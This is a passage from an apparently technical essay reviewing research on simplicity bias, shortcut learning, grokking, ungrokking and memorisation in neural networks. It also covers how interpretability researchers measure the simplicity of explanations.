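Studying the network cannot establish the premise about right answers, because that premise concerns the task. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its theory on such a premise. It assumes that many parameter settings fit the training distribution perfectly, that only one of them also works on the shifted inputs, and that this one is the simplest. The learner minimises the training loss plus a penalty for complexity. If every rival is more complex by at least a fixed margin, the learner's extra error on shifted inputs falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples.

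An experiment with images of circles motivated the theory. The circles came in eight combinations of size (large or small), colour (red or blue) and background (light or dark). An image generator trained on four of the combinations also drew the other four correctly. Ge and colleagues then studied a simpler version, in which a small network learns to copy three numbers. They trained it on inputs near four corners of a cube, and it also copied inputs near the other four. For comparison, they trained about 110 networks to copy inputs near the first four corners but give altered outputs near the rest. These networks consistently had a larger sum of squared weights than the network that copied inputs near all eight corners.

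In the comparison, the wrong answers tested took larger weights than the right ones. We would expect this, because most of the wrong answers were chosen at random and the networks were trained on extra examples of them. None of the wrong answers was a natural shortcut like the equal-count rule. On a task with a shortcut simpler than the target, the theorem's assumption would be false and the theorem would not apply.

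### When the simple rule is the shortcut

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used a task of this kind. Each training image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of an object, either of which is enough to determine the label. In one of the tests, the photograph still determines the label but the digit is random. A standard network scored about 10% on this test, no better than guessing, because it had learned to use only the digits, which are easier to tell apart than the photographs. The simpler rule of relying on the digits would have been the wrong one if the network's designer had meant it to recognise objects.

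*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that we should distrust simple solutions to hard problems such as vision, which took millions of years to evolve and has puzzled engineers for decades. If a trivial solution seems to work, even on held-out data, it probably relies on a superficial feature of the dataset. The paper therefore uses a low-capacity network to detect shortcuts. If that network does well on a supposedly hard task, the data probably contain one.

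This advice is compatible with Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable, because the two apply to different situations. We should expect a short mechanism in a network that has learned modular addition, because a short rule for it exists. Nobody knows a short rule for recognising dogs in photographs, so a short mechanism that does it well is suspicious.

When we know the target rule well enough to say how simple it is, we can usually compare the mechanism with it directly, which gives much stronger evidence than the mechanism's simplicity. I think simplicity is most useful when there is good reason to believe that the target has a short description but nobody knows what it is, as with an undiscovered physical law.

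### Whether training favours simple functions

If training tends to produce simple functions, that would help explain why large networks generalise at all. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied this with functions that take seven bits and return one bit. Such a function has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. After a network has fitted 64 of the inputs, 2^64 functions are still consistent with its training data.

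*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) measured a function's complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs. When networks were given random weights 100 million times, individual simple functions appeared much more often than individual complex ones. Roughly, each extra bit of complexity halves the probability of a particular function but doubles the number of functions at that level. For example, there are about 2^80 times as many functions with complexity 100 as with complexity 20, but each is about 2^80 times less likely, so the two levels are about equally likely overall. The paper says the bias exactly counteracts the growth in the number of functions.

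Mingard and colleagues weakened networks' bias towards simple functions to test whether it helps them generalise. They did this by starting tanh networks with larger random weights, which makes complex functions more likely. These networks still fit all 64 training inputs, but when the target was simple they did significantly worse on the other 64 than networks with smaller initial weights. Both kinds of network did badly when the target was very complex. Choosing at random among the functions that fit the training data gave results no better than chance. Even the weakened bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough to outweigh the far greater number of complex ones.

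These results are good evidence that a bias towards simplicity helps when the target is simple, but weaker evidence that a simple function is the right one. With the stronger bias, the function networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target. The training and test data also came from the same set of 128 inputs, so the experiments did not test a distribution shift.

Teney and colleagues accept that the simplicity bias exists and works well on average, but they dispute that it is always desirable. They attribute it largely to ReLU, the usual activation function (the nonlinear step in each neuron). For each of more than 20 datasets, they learned a new activation function by repeatedly training fresh networks with a candidate function and adjusting that function to improve the networks' accuracy on examples not used to train them.

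The new functions hardly improved ordinary image classification. They clearly helped when networks had to output the class of the same images as a number on a continuous scale, and there the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. New functions also closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees on 16 tabular datasets. On the digit-and-photograph task, one of them made the network rely more on the photographs, but after enough training the network again relied mainly on the digits.

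Complexity here means total variation, which is how much the output rises and falls along a straight path between two training inputs. A pattern that repeats many times has high total variation, even if a few characters of code can generate it. This helps explain why modular addition suits ReLU networks badly, although its rule is very short. Networks with a learned, wave-shaped activation function mastered addition modulo 27 about ten times faster.

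*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) lists other measures of simplicity, based on how straight the boundaries between classes are or on whether a network prefers a misleading feature to a reliable one, and proposes a new measure based on frequencies. Whether a task has a short program also depends on the programming language. Parity takes one line in an ordinary language but has no C-RASP program, and under the short-program conjecture only the program in the transformer's own language matters. A researcher therefore has to choose a measure before calling a mechanism simple, and the measure most natural to people may not be the one that best predicts what the network learns.

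### Circuit efficiency in grokking

Varma and colleagues have a more specific account of why networks move from memorised answers to the Fourier algorithm for modular addition. They call a mechanism efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. During training, the network minimises

(loss on the training answers) + α × ½‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of weight decay. Once the answers are right, larger logits reduce the first term further, but they usually require larger weights, which increase the second. A mechanism that gets larger logits from the same weights therefore tends to grow at the expense of others. Grokking follows if the general mechanism is more efficient but slower to learn.

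The amount of training data determines which mechanism is more efficient. A memorising network has to store each new example, while the addition algorithm can stay the same. Varma and colleagues tested this by comparing networks that memorised random answers with networks that used the Fourier algorithm. To produce logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the training set grew, but the Fourier networks did not. They concluded that there should be a critical training set size below which memorisation is more efficient.

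They confirmed a surprising prediction of this theory by training networks on the whole addition table and then continuing to train them on a small part of it. When that part was below the critical size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to nearly zero, even though none of the training answers contradicted the rule the networks had already learned. They call this ungrokking. As the theory also predicted, the final accuracy did not depend on the strength of weight decay. In another 200 runs, with training sets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six networks ended at middling accuracy (83% in one example).

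Ungrokking shows that further training can remove a general mechanism from a network, even when all the new data are correct. A claim that a network generalises may therefore no longer hold after developers update it.

Efficiency resembles description length, because memorising takes more resources as the data grows, while a rule takes the same amount. But the two measures differ widely on how many examples are needed before the rule beats memorising. A 200-bit rule is shorter than a list of answers once there are 30 examples. For efficiency, Varma and colleagues put that point somewhat below 1,500 examples, whose answers would take about 10,000 bits to list. The Fourier algorithm therefore takes far more to implement in weights than its short formula suggests.

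They acknowledge that the account is incomplete, because grokking can also occur without weight decay. They suspect that some other effect of training also favours efficient mechanisms. They do not explain why the general mechanism is slower to learn. Teney and colleagues' explanation, that ReLU networks are poorly suited to such tasks, might fill this gap.

The account assumes a sharp division between one efficient general mechanism and one inefficient way of memorising. Varma and colleagues doubt that realistic tasks divide so sharply, since a language model combines many mechanisms of widely varying efficiency. A shortcut can also be efficient, and in the bracket networks, weight decay favoured different rules at different depths. Efficiency on the training data is therefore some reason to expect that a network has learned a rule instead of memorising examples, but it does not determine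 which rule.

### Lookup without intermediate steps

Some tasks have no short solution. A team at Google DeepMind studied how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They found five neuron layers, with about 50,000 neurons in total, that reliably gave the sports of 1,500 athletes, but they could not fully explain how.

They argue that this kind of failure may be unavoidable. In a pure memorisation task, known cases help with new ones only by showing how common each answer is. They distinguish macrofeatures, which many inputs share, from microfeatures, which belong to a single input or a few closely related ones. In modular addition, a number's position on a circle is a useful macrofeature. Among athletes, having the first name George is also a macrofeature, but it doesn't help much to predict the athlete's sport.

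If no shared feature helps, the useful values inside the network can only be arbitrary mixtures of microfeatures. For example, a neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge, and so on for all 1,500 names. A list of these outputs describes the neuron exactly, but it is only another lookup table. Researchers cannot divide such a computation into meaningful steps the way they can divide addition into running totals.

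Finding meaningful intermediate values is more informative than failing to find them. If researchers find them, and interventions show that the network uses them, the network is doing more than pure lookup. If researchers find none, the network may be looking up answers, or the researchers may have missed the right description. The Google DeepMind team found that whenever they ruled out one account of the athlete network, several similar accounts remained possible.

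Many tasks mix general rules with memorisation, which the team call memorisation with rules of thumb. Most English nouns form the plural with "s", but a network has to memorise "children". The short rule can support a claim about unfamiliar regular nouns, but it does not identify which nouns are regular. A claim about all nouns would also require checking the stored exceptions.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, link understanding to compression. Data with no regularities cannot be compressed, and in this sense cannot be understood. But compression alone is not enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. The paper also requires an explanation's intermediate values to match the network's activations at each layer, which rules out explanations that only reproduce the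 outputs.

### Measuring the simplicity of an explanation

In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare three measures of an explanation's simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities the explanation mentions, conciseness is its description length, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that can generate it.

These measures can rank explanations differently. A stored table is simpler than the Fourier explanation if we count entities, because it is one entity and the Fourier explanation has five frequencies. But the table takes 26,000 bits to specify, while the choice of five frequencies out of 56 takes only 22 bits. The complete addition table would take about 87,000 bits to list, but a very short program can print it.

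The choice of simplicity measure matters in practice for sparse autoencoders, networks that describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. If simplicity means using few features at a time, a larger dictionary can look better just because its features are more specific. At the extreme, each feature could stand for one input, making the dictionary a lookup table again. Description length also counts the bits needed to identify each feature, about 10 for a dictionary of 1,000 and 20 for a dictionary of a million. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using description length avoids unwanted feature splitting and gives a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

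They treat simplicity as one of several explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. For choosing between explanations, they consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important. An explanation is fruitful if it succeeds on data that were not available when someone proposed it. It is hard to vary if small changes do not improve its balance of fit and complexity, which they define as

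log(probability of the observed data under the explanation) − (complexity of the explanation).

A long list of exceptions is usually easy to vary, because someone can add another whenever the rule fails. Fruitfulness is the explanatory virtue most directly relevant to generalisation, but measuring it requires new inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi support the virtues with philosophy of science and an analysis of existing methods, so their paper does not establish how well simplicity predicts a network's behaviour outside its training distribution. They also say that the right definition of simplicity for interpretability remains an open question.

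Some researchers regard Gross and colleagues' compact proofs as a promising way to assess explanations, because each proof measures accuracy and simplicity together. However, the length of a proof is mostly the amount of computation it requires. "Run the network on every input" is a short instruction, but it produces the longest proof. Proof length therefore measures how much checking an explanation saves, rather than how briefly it can be stated.

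Gross and colleagues also propose a more direct measure of what an explanation leaves open, called unexplained dimensionality. It is the number of values still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully if the explanation's assumptions about its structure were right. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, running every list leaves about 2^30 values, one for each of the 64 logits on each of the 16.8 million lists. The proof that checks cases with equal smaller numbers leaves about 2^14, and the one that also simplifies the attention scores leaves about 2^12.

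But the simplified attention scores do not exactly match the network's, so a low count can come from assumptions that are only roughly true. Researchers who use an explanation's simplicity as evidence about a network should also report how closely the explanation matches the network on the inputs that the claim covers.
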